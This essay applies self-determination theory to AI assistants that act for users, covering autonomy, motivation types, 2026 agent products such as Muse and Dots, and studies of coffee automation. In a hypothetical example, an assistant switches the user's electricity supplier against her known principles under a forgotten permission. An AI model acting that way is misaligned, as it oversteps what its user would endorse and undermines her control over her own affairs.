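# Self-Determination Theory and AI Assistants: When Delegating Everyday Tasks Costs Users Autonomy

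## What self-determination theory means by autonomy

Self-determination theory is a theory of human motivation and wellbeing that the psychologists Edward Deci and Richard Ryan have developed over more than four decades. Researchers now use it to study education, health care, sport, parenting and technology. Its best-known claim is that people do well when they meet three basic psychological needs: autonomy, competence and relatedness. AI assistants can now pay bills, book travel and write messages, so users may naturally worry that delegating enough everyday tasks also means giving up some autonomy. Whether they are right depends a good deal on what "autonomy" means, and Deci and Ryan define it more narrowly than most people do.

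On Deci and Ryan's definition, whether delegating a task reduces a person's autonomy depends on why she delegated it and whether she stands behind what the assistant then did. Suppose Ruth asks an assistant to pay her electricity bill, plan dinner for her family and write a condolence note to a colleague whose father has died. Most people would probably say that delegating the note could reduce her autonomy, perhaps the dinner too, but surely not the bill. If autonomy meant doing things without help, delegating the bill would reduce it as much as delegating the note. Deci and Ryan's definition avoids that odd result, but it also means that nobody can tell from the list of tasks alone which one reduced Ruth's autonomy.

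### The three needs

In their short encyclopedia entry *Self-Determination Theory*, Ryan and Deci (2022) compare the three needs to nutrients. A need is something everyone does worse without, whatever their culture and whether or not they value it. A person can badly want money or popularity without needing either in this sense.

Autonomy is the experience of willingly endorsing one's own actions. Competence is the experience of being effective and able to meet the demands of what one is doing. Relatedness is the experience of caring for others and being cared for by them. Cooking can give Ruth all three at once when she wants to cook, the sauce comes out right, and the family sits down together. If she gives up cooking and misses it, she may be missing any of the three. If she misses being good at sauces, she has lost some competence, but her autonomy may be unchanged.

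Ryan and Deci also distinguish the frustration of a need from low satisfaction. A need goes unsatisfied when nothing in a person's surroundings supports it, and is frustrated when something actively works against it. If Ruth has little to decide one evening and drifts through the leftovers, her need for autonomy is not fully satisfied. If her husband dictates the menu and sulks when she changes it, that need is frustrated. The questionnaire that Chen and colleagues published in 2015, one of the standard instruments in the field, scores satisfaction and frustration separately. Ryan and Deci link frustrated needs to defensiveness, rigidity and psychological disorder, which are much more serious than a dull evening. A survey in which heavy users of assistants reported less autonomy satisfaction than other people would not, by itself, show that assistants frustrate anyone's need for autonomy.

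### From pressure to interest

Many earlier psychologists treated motivation as a quantity. In *Building a Science of Motivated Persons*, Ryan, Deci and colleagues sort it by kind, and arrange the kinds by how far people experience what they do as their own. They started from Richard de Charms's 1968 idea that people sometimes feel like the origin of their own behaviour and sometimes like a pawn. De Charms thought people feel like origins when they do something for its own sake and like pawns when they do it for a payoff. But adults do many things for a payoff, and do some of them willingly, so Deci and Ryan divided acting for a payoff into four kinds and put acting out of interest at the most autonomous end. Cooking a weeknight dinner shows the whole range.

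At the controlled end, Ruth cooks because there will be a row if she doesn't. Deci and Ryan call this external regulation, in which a person acts because someone else has attached a reward or punishment to the behaviour. It can work very well, but only while the consequence lasts, so Ruth stops cooking and eats toast when her husband is away for the week. It also tends to produce mediocre cooking, because she concentrates on having food on the table by seven to avoid the row, and cares about the food itself only as far as it helps with that.

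Without her husband's temper, nobody would mind if Ruth ordered a pizza, but she would still cook because ordering one would make her feel like a bad mother. This is introjected regulation. The pressure comes from inside her, as guilt, shame or a need to keep up her opinion of herself. An observer would say she had chosen freely, but Ryan and colleagues still class her behavior as controlled because she feels pushed. They connect introjected regulation with parents who show affection only when a child meets their standards.

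A different Ruth finds cooking a bit of a chore but thinks that home-cooked food is good for her children. Deci and Ryan call this identified regulation. Her motive is still technically extrinsic, since she cooks for the sake of her children's health, but she sincerely endorses that reason. This is the point on the range where motivation changes from controlled to autonomous.

Reasons that a person endorses can still conflict. Ruth may value both home cooking and the evening run it leaves no time for, and feel vaguely torn every day at six. If she has settled how the two fit together, and cooking fits with the rest of what she cares about, her motivation to cook is integrated. This is the most autonomous form of extrinsic motivation, which is motivation to do something for its results.

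Ruth may also cook simply because she likes it. This is intrinsic motivation, doing something because it is interesting or enjoyable, and it is the kind Deci and Ryan studied first. Ryan and Deci report that rewards, deadlines, evaluation and close supervision tend to weaken it. They add that integrated motivation does not turn into interest. A person who is wholeheartedly committed to feeding her family well can cook autonomously without ever coming to enjoy it.

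Real people mostly have several of these reasons at once. Researchers therefore ask them to rate each reason separately, and often combine the ratings into a single score, the Relative Autonomy Index, which weights each kind by its place in the range. A common version, which leaves integrated motivation out, is:

score = (2 × intrinsic) + identified − introjected − (2 × external)

Say Ruth rates her reasons for cooking from 1 to 5, giving interest a 2, valuing it a 5, guilt a 4 and outside pressure a 1. Her score is 4 + 5 − 4 − 2 = 3. Her neighbour mildly enjoys cooking, doesn't consider it especially important and seldom feels guilty, so she rates the same reasons 3, 1, 2 and 1. Her score is 6 + 1 − 2 − 2, which is also 3. But an assistant that took over the cooking would affect them quite differently. The neighbour would lose a small pleasure, while Ruth might feel less guilty, or guiltier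 because a machine was feeding her children. Ryan and colleagues warn that each kind of motivation has its own dynamics, which a summary score hides. The ordering of the kinds has decent support. They cite a 2017 meta-analysis by Howard, Gagné and Bureau in which adjacent kinds of motivation correlated more strongly than distant ones, as they should if the range is real.

### Control, dependence and choice

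For Deci and Ryan, the opposite of autonomy is being controlled, which means acting because of outside compulsion or a pressure one has absorbed, such as guilt. People act autonomously when they act for reasons they value, whether or not they have help. Dependence is a separate matter, and Ryan and Deci explicitly say that people can be "autonomously dependent" on their partners.

In self-determination theory, a person can depend on someone else and still be autonomous. If Ruth breaks her leg and her sister cooks all her meals for a month, Ruth's autonomy is intact as long as she is glad of the arrangement and would choose it again. It would suffer if her sister used the cooking as leverage. If Ruth instead has flu and makes herself cook because she would be ashamed to accept help, she is independent but acting under introjected pressure. By this theory, she is less autonomous than when she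 gladly relied on her sister. Ryan and Deci report, from research on close relationships, that people need autonomy within a relationship to be satisfied with it, however much they depend on each other.

Autonomy also differs from having many options, although offering people a choice does tend to strengthen their intrinsic motivation. People can have either one without the other. "Lasagne or curry, but you're cooking it" lets Ruth choose the dish but gives her no say over having to cook, which is what she minds. If she gets a single suggestion and is happy to take it, she fully endorses the result despite having had no other options. An assistant that offers her forty recipes instead of four does not increase her autonomy in proportion, and the extra choices may just tire her.

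Autonomy also differs from control over details. People who follow a recipe to the gram give up the details on purpose, because they want the dish it makes. If Ruth cooks to avoid a row, she can pick every ingredient herself and still feel like a pawn. Who settles a detail matters when a person cares about it, and which details people care about varies, so there is no general rule that more control over details means more autonomy.

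One objection is that this account makes autonomy too easy to achieve. If willing endorsement is enough, someone who lets a machine run her whole life counts as autonomous as long as she is happy with the arrangement. Ryan and colleagues partly answer this objection. They describe autonomy as a way of functioning in which a person acts with awareness and in line with her values, rather than as merely a feeling. They also say people can reflect on their attitudes and make informed choices about them. If Ruth's contentment would collapse as soon as she learned what the assistant had been doing, it does not fit that description very well. The weakness is in measurement, because researchers have often assessed people's motives by asking them, and a questionnaire measures how willing Ruth feels much more reliably than how much she knows.

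### What assistants now do

How much Ruth knows now matters in practice, because assistants can act without her watching. Delegation here means handing all or part of a task to an assistant that carries it out on the user's behalf, and users can delegate more or less of a task. A chatbot that answers a question about casseroles leaves the rest of the job to Ruth. One that drafts her note leaves her to read, change and send it. *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy* (Ortutay, 2026) describes the next step, in which an agent (an assistant that takes actions itself) can in theory receive a coworker's email, work out what the user might want to say and send the reply. A person who delegates this much may never see the reply.

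Two products from the autumn of 2026 work this way for ordinary consumers. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) announced the first on 8 September, as a personal agent that helps people with their goals and suggests ideas. At launch it was open only to adults in the United States, who could message it in its own app or in WhatsApp. According to Meta, Muse can send email, book travel, fill in forms and negotiate for the user, and it keeps working after the user closes the app. It also makes unprompted suggestions. In one of Meta's examples, Muse turns a recipe video the user saved on Instagram into a grocery list. In another, it proposes a dinner party menu that suits the guests' dietary restrictions, then sends the invitations.

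OpenAI followed on 29 September with Dots, which *Introducing dots* calls "always-on agents". Each Dot has its own cloud computer and browser, and at launch users could link it to over 4,000 apps, according to Keverenge (2026), in *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent*. At first, personal accounts could get Dots only with a $100-a-month subscription. On 2 December OpenAI extended them to its $20 plan, and for the first time to Britain, Switzerland and the European Economic Area, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, also published that day, promises that Dots will "find ways to help before you ask". A Dot might notice that the user's internet bill has gone up and look for a better deal. It might find that a television the user bought a few weeks ago now costs $300 less, check the shop's price-match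 policy, and start a refund request once the user approves. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) describe a trial, which began on 28 October for US subscribers to the $100 plan, in which a Dot can start a conversation by texting its user updates that may be relevant.

Both companies build in approval steps, where the assistant stops until the user accepts, changes or rejects what it proposes. Muse checks with the user before sensitive actions such as sending an email or making a purchase. It also keeps a full record of what it has done and plans to do, and lets users decide, for instance, whether it may only read their email or also send it. Dots also ask for approval before sensitive actions, and US subscribers can approve a Dot's purchases through a feature called ChatGPT Wallet (Keverenge, 2026, *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide*).

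Approval can also be permanent. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT*, a help page about connected apps in general, not Dots specifically, describes an "Always allow" setting. Where it is available, the user agrees once and supported actions run without asking again, though riskier ones may still need confirmation. So Ruth might be asked to approve a payment, or the same payment might go through under a permission she gave months ago, or it might begin with a suggestion she never asked for.

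### When handing over a task costs autonomy

Applying the theory to delegation takes a small adjustment. Deci and Ryan built it to explain people's own behaviour, and when an assistant pays the bill, Ruth's own behaviour is delegating the payment. Her motives for delegating can range from pressure to interest. She may delegate dinner because she would rather be running, or because she values time with her children more than time cooking. Those reasons are autonomous, so delegating for them does not reduce her autonomy. If she only ever cooked out of guilt, and can delegate the cooking without guilt, she may end the evening with more autonomy than she started with.

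Her motives for delegating can just as easily be bad. Her employer may insist that she answer her mail through an assistant. Or she may hand over her letters because everyone she knows seems to get twice as much done and she feels lazy writing her own, which is introjection again, this time about delegating. An assistant that texts first could add to the pressure. A message saying that the internet bill has gone up is information, but a fifth reminder that she hasn't yet accepted the better deal is closer to nagging. Psychologists use the term autonomy support for offering people real choice, giving reasons and avoiding pressure. An unprompted suggestion can meet that standard if it is easy to turn down.

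Delegation is harder to classify when the user doesn't notice it. Suppose an assistant answers a friend's invitation under a standing permission and Ruth never finds out. She feels no pressure, so if autonomy is purely a matter of experience, hers is unaffected. But the stricter description that Ryan and colleagues give requires awareness, and Ruth can't endorse a reply she doesn't know exists. The reply probably does nothing to satisfy her need for autonomy, and frustrates it, if at all, only when she finds out. This is an inference from the theory, which was not developed with software agents in mind. It also doesn't mean that people lose autonomy whenever they stop noticing a delegated task. Many people have had a bank pay their electricity bill automatically for years without thinking about it, and they have lost nothing, because they agreed to the whole arrangement and would agree again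 if reminded. Ruth's case is different because she would have cared how the invitation was answered.

Ruth can also notice what the assistant has done and still not endorse it. Suppose it writes a condolence note telling her colleague that his father is in a better place. Ruth doesn't believe that and would never say it, but it is late, so she presses the approval button. This is a problem for her autonomy because a message she doesn't endorse has gone out in her name, even though she consented to sending it. Whether she feels that the note is hers is a related question, which researchers measure separately as psychological ownership.

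Either the note or the bill could be the task that reduces Ruth's autonomy. She might have known what she wanted to tell her colleague, asked only for help in putting it plainly, and revised the draft until it expressed what she meant. That help would not reduce her autonomy. Delegating the bill would reduce it, though, if over the same weeks the assistant moved her electricity account to a cheaper supplier that she had refused on principle to deal with, relying on a permission she gave in the spring and had since forgotten.

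## How well autonomy and competence predict wellbeing

If an assistant switches Ruth's electricity supplier against her wishes, she loses some autonomy, and how much that matters depends partly on whether people with more autonomy live better. People who report more autonomy generally also report better moods and more satisfaction with their lives, and this correlation is stronger than most that psychologists find. But competence usually predicts wellbeing at least as well, and there is much more evidence that autonomy and happiness are correlated than that increasing people's autonomy makes them happier.

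### How researchers measure the needs

Almost all of this research relies on questionnaires. People read statements about their life, their job or one activity and mark how far they agree, often on a scale from 1 to 7. Researchers average the answers for each need. Invented examples in the same style are "This week I did things because I really wanted to" for autonomy, "This week I coped well with difficult tasks" for competence, and "I felt pushed into things I would never have chosen" for frustrated autonomy. After a dull week, someone could disagree with both the first and the last statement, having felt neither eager nor pressured.

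Researchers also measure wellbeing with questionnaires, most often asking about positive affect (feelings such as enthusiasm and interest), negative affect (feelings such as distress and irritability) or satisfaction with life as a whole. Autonomy predicts some of these much better than others.

### The size of the link

*We Know This Much is (Meta-Analytically) True* (Ryan, Duineveld and colleagues, 2022) is the broadest summary of the evidence. It covers 60 meta-analyses of self-determination theory, each of which pools the results of many studies to estimate an average. Ryan co-founded the theory, so the review is not neutral, but a supplementary table, *Summary of Meta-Analyses Included*, gives the figures from every meta-analysis for anyone to check.

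The most direct test of the theory's main claim is a 2021 meta-analysis by Stanley and colleagues, who pooled 16 studies of needs and mood. Van den Broeck and colleagues did the same for employees in 2016, Teixeira and colleagues for people exercising in 2018, and Tang and colleagues for older people in 2020. The researchers converted all the results to correlations (r), which run from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no straight-line relationship.

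| Meta-analysis | What the needs predict | Autonomy (r) | Competence (r) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanley and colleagues | Positive affect | .39 | .45 |
| Stanley and colleagues | Negative affect | −.30 | −.33 |
| Van den Broeck and colleagues | General wellbeing of employees | .44 | .49 |
| Van den Broeck and colleagues | Life satisfaction of employees | .23 | .25 |
| Tang and colleagues | Depression in older people | −.27 | −.37 |
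| Teixeira and colleagues | Positive affect in exercise | .25 | .52 |

The correlation between autonomy and positive affect is .39. Squaring it gives the share of variation the two measures have in common, so differences in autonomy statistically account for about 15 percent of the differences in people's positive mood. The rest reflects other factors and measurement error. If both scores follow a bell curve, about 63 of every 100 people in the more autonomous half of a large group will also be in the more cheerful half, compared with 50 if the two were unrelated.

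The correlation of .39 with mood is large for psychology, and few single things predict mood much better. Ryan and colleagues cite a review by Gignac and Szodorai of 708 meta-analytic correlations in the field, only a quarter of which were larger than .29. The .23 correlation with life satisfaction is closer to ordinary and accounts for only about 5 percent of the variation.

These are also averages over studies whose results differ. In Stanley's data, chance differences between samples could not explain about 92 percent of the variation between studies in the link between autonomy and positive affect. The links were stronger among women than men, among students than employees, and with newer questionnaires than older ones. The figures for older people are even less certain, since the one for autonomy and depression comes from four samples totaling 350 people.

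### Separating autonomy from competence

Competence has the larger figure in every row of the table, though often only slightly. A 2021 meta-analysis by Serie and colleagues found the reverse using rough stand-ins for the needs, with .35 for agency (autonomy) and .28 for excellence in work (competence). Overall, these results give little support to the idea that autonomy is the need that matters most for wellbeing.

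A bigger difficulty is that people who score high on one need tend to score high on the other. In a 2022 meta-analysis of students by Bureau and colleagues, autonomy and competence correlated at about .77. When two predictors overlap that much, most of what one predicts the other predicts as well. The share of variation they account for together is:

R² = (a² + c² − 2 × a × c × o) ÷ (1 − o²)

Here a and c are the correlations of autonomy and competence with mood, and o, the overlap, is their correlation with each other. With Stanley's figures, competence alone accounts for 20.3 percent of the variation in positive affect. Adding autonomy raises that to 23.9 percent if the overlap is .50, but only to 20.7 percent if it is .77, which hardly justifies the extra questions. The calculation is rough because it combines figures from different groups of people, and because Bureau's figure is corrected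 for measurement error, which makes it larger than the raw one. But it shows how little we can infer about autonomy's own contribution from its correlation of .39.

The overlap doesn't show that autonomy is unimportant, either. Having a say over what she does may let Ruth take up things she becomes good at, so autonomy may improve her mood partly through competence. Slemp, Field and colleagues (2024), in *Interpersonal Supports for Basic Psychological Needs*, expect influence in both directions, since being good at things also opens up more options. Their meta-analysis is much larger, with 881 samples and 443,556 people, but it covers how well parents, bosses, teachers and friends support someone's needs. Such support was strongly associated with wellbeing. Support for competence and for relatedness also helped to predict how satisfied people's needs were after the researchers controlled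 for autonomy support, so people seem to need more from others than being given a say.

Delegation may affect autonomy and competence differently. People who feel in charge of what they are doing usually also feel reasonably good at it. But a person who gladly hands her cooking to an assistant might keep all of her autonomy while slowly losing her sense of being a good cook. We can't infer much about her wellbeing from surveys in which autonomy and competence rise and fall together.

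### From correlation to cause

Most of these correlations come from surveys in which people reported on their needs and their wellbeing at the same time. Ryan and colleagues call this the most striking feature of the collection and admit that it can be "unsatisfying" to anyone interested in causes. A person may remember her week as more freely chosen because she is cheerful. Money, health or a decent boss could also improve both her mood and her autonomy without either affecting the other.

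Surveys like these also mostly compare different people. They suggest that Ruth is probably happier than a neighbour who feels pushed around all day. They don't show that Ruth's own mood will drop in a week when she has less say than usual, which is closer to what someone wondering about an assistant wants to know. Slemp and colleagues found that some of the links in their data were weaker when researchers left a longer gap between measurements. That could mean that a passing mood affected both sets of answers, or that support does help but the benefit fades.

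Experiments avoid some of these problems because the researcher decides who gets more autonomy. Langer and Rodin's 1976 nursing-home study resembles delegation in that some residents made their own choices and tended a plant, while staff did this for others. But the plant gave residents a daily job and a living thing to look after as well as a say in something, so any benefit might have come from competence or just from having something to do. The study also needed a later correction. It is more useful as an illustration of how hard it is to change autonomy alone than as a measure of how much choice helps.

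Patall, Cooper and Robinson's 2008 meta-analysis of 41 studies from three decades isolated choice better. According to Ryan and colleagues, it found that giving people a choice raised their intrinsic motivation by 0.30 of a standard deviation, which is equivalent to a correlation of .15, or about 2 percent of the variation. Choice also increased effort a little and had a very small effect on later learning. These effects are modest, but many of the choices were small too, and a brief choice in an experiment gives people much less autonomy than years of having a say at work. The results cover motivation, effort, learning and similar outcomes but not wellbeing, so they support one step in the theory without testing whether autonomy leads to a better life.

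Offering more options raised motivation only up to a point, after which choosing seemed to become tiring. The benefit was smaller when choosing took a lot of effort or when people were also offered a reward. The choices that raised motivation most had no bearing on the task, such as which colour of pen to use or what music to play while exercising. Patall's team guessed that these choices let people express who they are, and Ryan and colleagues concede that self-determination theory has no more specific explanation. The result is slightly awkward, because letting Ruth pick her assistant's voice might make her keener to use it without giving her any more say over her bills.

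Other experiments do measure psychological health, but they change more than autonomy. In 2021, Ntoumanis and colleagues pooled 73 experimental studies of health programmes based on self-determination theory. By the end of the programmes, participants scored 0.37 standard deviations higher than the comparison groups on autonomy, 0.31 higher on competence and 0.29 higher on psychological health. In the ten studies that followed up psychological health later, the advantage was 0.14. This is some of the better evidence that supporting people's psychological needs makes them feel better. But the programmes aimed to support several needs together and to change people's habits, and someone who has started exercising may feel better because of the exercise.

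Autonomy and competence may also sometimes move in opposite directions. In a 2017 meta-analysis, Steingut and colleagues looked at experiments that gave people a reason for doing a task. Getting a reason raised people's sense of autonomy by 0.40 of a standard deviation but lowered their sense of competence by 0.19. The autonomy figure is tentative because it comes from only four studies with 320 people.

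### When the same person answers every question

A more basic objection is that people report both how well their needs are met and how well they feel, in answer to similar questions. Someone who agrees that she spent the week doing what she really wanted has almost said that she had a good week. Some of the correlation between autonomy and positive affect may therefore come from measuring nearly the same thing twice. Ryan and colleagues acknowledge that overlapping content and shared methods can change the size of these effects, but they don't estimate by how much.

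Research on salespeople gives a rough idea of how much a correlation can depend on both measures coming from the same person. In a 2022 meta-analysis by Good and colleagues, intrinsic motivation correlated at .44 with salespeople's ratings of their own performance. The correlation was less than half as large with objective measures such as sales (.19) and with managers' ratings (.12). Motivation isn't need satisfaction and sales aren't wellbeing, so these results don't justify reducing the figures in the table by the same proportion. Wellbeing is also partly a matter of how people feel, which they can report better than anyone else.

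Among employees, autonomy correlated at .49 with positive affect but only .23 with life satisfaction. This gap would also be expected if answers to questions about needs partly reflect people's current mood. Another possible explanation is that the questions covered needs at work, while life satisfaction also depends on other things, such as marriage.

Measurement error can also make a link look too weak. If people answer carelessly or read a question in different ways, the random noise hides some of the real relationship. The supplementary table lists a second pair of figures for employees' general wellbeing, corrected for this noise. They are .52 for autonomy and .58 for competence, compared with .44 and .49 uncorrected. Both pairs come from 16 samples with 5,602 people, so they are almost certainly the same data before and after correction and shouldn't count as two findings. The correction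 doesn't address overlapping questions, which can make a link look too strong, so the true figure for autonomy could be higher or lower than .44.

Van den Broeck's team found that satisfied needs predicted good outcomes better than they predicted the absence of bad ones, and wondered whether these were basic needs. Ryan and colleagues reply that frustrated needs predict distress better than low satisfaction does. This answer is reasonable and fits the theory, but they also report that, as of their review, nobody had pooled the studies linking frustrated needs to ill-being. This leaves a gap in the evidence about the most serious harm an assistant could do, which is to pressure its user or override her wishes.

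### Choice and culture

Another objection, from Iyengar and Lepper, is that choice may matter less in some cultures. Someone who has always expected her parents to have a large say in her career may feel at ease when they suggest one, and may not want the options a researcher offers her.

Supporters of the theory answer that she can still be acting autonomously, since autonomy in Deci and Ryan's sense doesn't depend on having many options. But they could explain away any result about choice this way, so their reply is only convincing if autonomy, measured separately, predicts wellbeing in those cultures too.

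The link between autonomy and wellbeing seems so far to hold across cultures. In 2018, Yu and colleagues compared East Asian and Western countries using 36 samples with almost 13,000 people. Autonomy correlated with wellbeing at .46 overall, with no detectable difference between the two types of culture. Slemp and colleagues found that the effects of need support were generally stable across cultures. Where they did find a difference for autonomy, autonomy support was more weakly associated with autonomous motivation in more individualist countries, which is the opposite of what we would expect if autonomy mattered mainly in individualist cultures.

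Yu's team measured people's autonomy, not how many options they had, so none of this shows that choice itself matters equally everywhere. Ryan and colleagues note that few of the studies come from Africa or South America. Howard and Slemp (2026) still list universality among the claims that need further testing. They are building a public database of research on the theory, with about 30,000 results from over 2,000 articles so far, partly because such questions are hard to answer with small collections of studies.

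Research on parents also tests whether the theory's distinction between autonomy and independence matters. Bradshaw and colleagues compared studies that measured support for autonomy in Deci and Ryan's sense with studies that mixed it up with encouraging children to do without help. The average link with children's wellbeing did not differ significantly between the two groups of studies, but the estimates were much less precise in the mixed group. Ryan and colleagues take this as support for the distinction, but it is fairly weak support because imprecise estimates can have many causes, including a shortage of studies.

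### Does the pattern hold for products?

Most of this evidence is about work, school, sport and family life. People can quit an app more easily than a job, and an app may be too small a part of life to affect their basic needs. Bennett and Mekler (2024), in *Beyond Intrinsic Motivation*, tested whether the pattern also appears when people use technology. They asked 497 adults to describe a product they had used frequently over the past two months. They randomly assigned about half to choose a product they felt good about and the rest to choose one they did not. Participants then rated their reasons for using it, how far it satisfied their needs, how it made them feel and how easy it was to use.

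Bennett and Mekler used latent profile analysis, a statistical method for finding groups of people with similar patterns of scores. They chose it to avoid reducing people's motives to the single Relative Autonomy Index, whose weights critics consider rather arbitrary. They included amotivation, which means acting without any real intention or without seeing the point. Five groups fitted the data best.

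People in the "High Quality" group used the product because they enjoyed it and it fitted their values and self-image. The "Medium" group enjoyed it about as much, but it mattered less to them personally. The "External" group used it under pressure, and 55 percent stressed that they had little choice, often because an employer or everyone they knew used it. The "Amotivated" group had hardly any reason to use the product and mostly disliked it. The last group, "Amotivated-Intrinsic", also saw no point in using it but enjoyed it.

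Groups with more autonomous reasons for using a product generally found that it satisfied their needs more, and they felt better using it. Autonomy satisfaction often differed by more than one point out of seven between adjacent groups. Competence fit this pattern less closely. The External group scored slightly but not significantly higher on it than the Medium group, possibly because people get good at software their job requires them to use.

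Enjoyment did not reliably indicate how well a product satisfied people's needs. The High Quality and Medium groups enjoyed their products about equally, yet the High Quality group's needs were clearly better satisfied. Bennett and Mekler connect this with how well the product fitted into the rest of people's lives. The Amotivated-Intrinsic group got as much pleasure from the product as the Medium group and found it easy to use, but their basic needs were poorly satisfied, and 63 percent described compulsion or empty habit. Nearly three quarters of this group were writing about social media. One participant said a product "means nothing except a technology I have to stop using".

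These people did something because they enjoyed it, yet wished they could stop. This is a problem for self-determination theory, which treats intrinsic motivation as autonomous by definition. They also felt about as responsible for what happened as the High Quality group did, so a user who says the results are her own doing may still be using a product in a way she doesn't endorse. A company that judged such a product by how pleasant and easy it was, or by how often people came back, would conclude that the product was doing well.

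The survey has the same weaknesses as the rest of this research. Participants answered every question themselves in one sitting, so a bad opinion of a product could have lowered all their ratings together. Different groups also tended to describe different kinds of product, which makes it hard to separate the effect of people's motives from the effect of a product such as Instagram. Only 3 percent of participants, or about 15 people, chose an AI chatbot, and another 4 percent chose a voice assistant. Because everyone had to choose something they used frequently, the survey would have missed people who rarely open their assistant, such as someone whose assistant pays her bills for months without her opening it.

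## What is lost when a machine takes over an activity

Hardly anyone would miss paying bills if an assistant took over, but plenty of people would miss cooking. To find out what they would miss, researchers need the same people to do a task both with and without a machine. Design researchers at the University of Siegen in Germany did this in studies of coffee making. People felt more competent when they made coffee by hand than when they pressed a button, and they found it more stimulating. But the studies give little reason to think that pressing the button made them feel less autonomous.

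### Coffee by hand and by machine

Klapperich, Uhde and Hassenzahl (2019), in *Understanding and Designing Automation with Peoples' Wellbeing in Mind*, summarise four studies, two in the laboratory and two in people's daily lives. In the earliest, 20 people made coffee in a laboratory in two ways. One used a pad machine, which does nearly everything at the press of a button, and the other used a hand grinder and an Italian stovetop pot. The study was partly meant to find out what people enjoyed, so after each round they named their best and worst moments as well as rating their mood and their needs.

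Making coffee by hand took 11 minutes and 22 seconds on average, compared with 3 minutes and 3 seconds with the machine. People still rated making it by hand as the better experience, and felt more competent and more stimulated. The researchers count stimulation as a need, which self-determination theory doesn't. People also had more negative feelings when making coffee by hand, because cranking the grinder was tiring, the tools were awkward and the coffee sometimes disappointed them. The best moment was usually drinking the coffee when they used the machine, but some part of making it when they did it by hand.

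People complained about waiting for the coffee machine, even though it was almost four times as fast as making coffee by hand. Waiting did not bother people who were busy grinding. Klapperich and colleagues write that 19 of the 20 participants named the wait as their worst moment, although the team has also published the figure as 7 of 20.

A laboratory setting probably makes slow coffee look better than it would at home, since participants have set the time aside and have nothing else to do. The team therefore studied 25 people, aged 17 to 77, in ten households that already owned automatic machines. For the first week, participants made coffee as usual and filled in a short questionnaire each time. For the second week, the researchers gave each household a hand grinder, a bag of beans and a French press, asked everyone to try them at least once, and otherwise left them to do as they liked.

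The households reported making coffee 472 times, 273 of them in the first week and 199 in the second. In the second week they made it by hand 106 times, or 53 percent. That week, six people used only the hand kit, six never used it, ten used both, and three made no coffee.

| | Machine, week one | Machine, week two | By hand, week two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mood (−4 to 4) | 1.18 | 1.11 | 2.10 |
| Competence (1 to 5) | 2.70 | 2.68 | 3.54 |
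| Stimulation (1 to 5) | 2.39 | 2.37 | 3.86 |

People's mood score, their positive feelings minus their negative ones, was clearly higher for coffee made by hand than for machine coffee in either week. Competence and stimulation were significantly higher only when compared with machine coffee from the same week, though the gap from week one was almost as wide. The stimulation score for machine coffee fell from 2.39 to 2.37 once people had an alternative, which is too small a drop to support Klapperich and colleagues' claim that it became less stimulating.

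### What happened to autonomy

The households reported no difference in autonomy or relatedness between making coffee by hand and by machine. Of the six needs the researchers measured, only competence and stimulation differed.

This is roughly what we should expect under Deci and Ryan's definition. These people already used their machines every day, and in the second week they could choose the method each time. They got less out of pressing the button, but nobody had pressured them to press it.

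The written comments seem to suggest the opposite. People described 89 bad moments with their machines, and the researchers classed 26 of them as a lack of autonomy or control. Of these, 14 were about noise, because the built-in grinders started at full speed, and 12 were about a wait that people couldn't shorten. These are complaints about control over details, and someone who can't quieten her grinder may still want the coffee. With enough of these annoyances, she might begin to feel that the machine controlled her mornings, but the autonomy scores show no sign of that.

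Most of the other complaints were about chores such as filling the water tank, topping up the beans and descaling. The machine did the grinding and brewing, which people turned out to enjoy doing themselves, and they were left with the maintenance. People also described 44 bad moments when making coffee by hand, of which half were about the effort and another 11 about how long it took.

### How much seven people can show

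Although 25 people took part in the household study, the scores in the table come from far fewer. When a study measures the same people under several conditions, a figure called the error degrees of freedom reveals how many of them the analysis included:

error degrees of freedom = (conditions − 1) × (people − 1)

There were three conditions, one for each column of the table. The researchers report 18 degrees of freedom for mood, so that analysis covered 10 people. They report 12 for the needs, so that analysis covered 7.

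Ten participants made coffee both ways in the second week, and only they could have supplied scores for all three conditions. The six who never used the hand kit are therefore missing from the comparison, and they are the people most likely to think that machine coffee is fine. The small sample also weakens the finding on autonomy. With seven people, only a large difference would show up, so the study can't rule out a modest loss.

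People also chose when to make coffee by hand, and probably did so on unhurried mornings, when they would have been in a better mood anyway. The kit was new to them, too. Novelty accounted for only 5 of the 49 good moments they described with it, but a week is too short to tell whether grinding beans stays enjoyable or becomes a chore.

The ratings cover only the few minutes people spent making coffee. Nobody asked whether they had a better day or were more satisfied with their lives, and someone who saves eight minutes may spend them on something she likes more. The gain in competence is still fairly believable, because it appeared both in the laboratory and at home. But it reflects only how capable people felt while making a drink, and we don't know how much of that feeling lasts afterward.

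### An electric grinder with a crank

If people enjoy grinding but not the effort, a designer could try to remove only the effort. The team calls this "automation from below". It adds power to something people do themselves, as an electric bicycle does with pedalling, whereas ordinary automation takes over the whole activity and leaves the user only a button to press.

Researchers built an electric coffee grinder with a crank and called it Hotzenplotz. The crank isn't connected to the blades. Instead, a sensor measures how fast the user turns it, and a small computer adjusts the motor's speed to match. From an engineering standpoint, the crank is pointless because a switch would do the same job.

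Fifteen people tried Hotzenplotz in the laboratory alongside a hand grinder and an ordinary electric one. They found cranking Hotzenplotz or the hand grinder more pleasant and more fulfilling than pressing a switch. They also rated Hotzenplotz as more practical than the other two, perhaps because it ground finely with little effort. They wanted the electric grinder to finish sooner, thought the hand grinder took about the right time, and wanted to go on longer with Hotzenplotz.

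Eight people then used Hotzenplotz for a week and an automatic grinder for another week in their everyday lives. They again found Hotzenplotz more fulfilling, with an average score of 3.24 out of 5 across the six needs, compared with 2.51 for the automatic grinder. Competence was 2.98 against 2.07, and stimulation 3.77 against 2.48. But they used Hotzenplotz for only 40 of the 99 times they ground coffee, and the automatic grinder for the other 59.

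Their interviews suggest why. One participant found the automatic grinder meaningless because "I'm not needed for it". Another felt that the process had got lost, but liked being able to do something else in the meantime. People can find an activity rewarding and still not want to do it every morning. A designer who looked only at how fulfilling each use was would therefore overestimate the benefit of the hand-cranked grinder, while one who looked only at how often people used each grinder would wrongly conclude that they preferred the automatic one.

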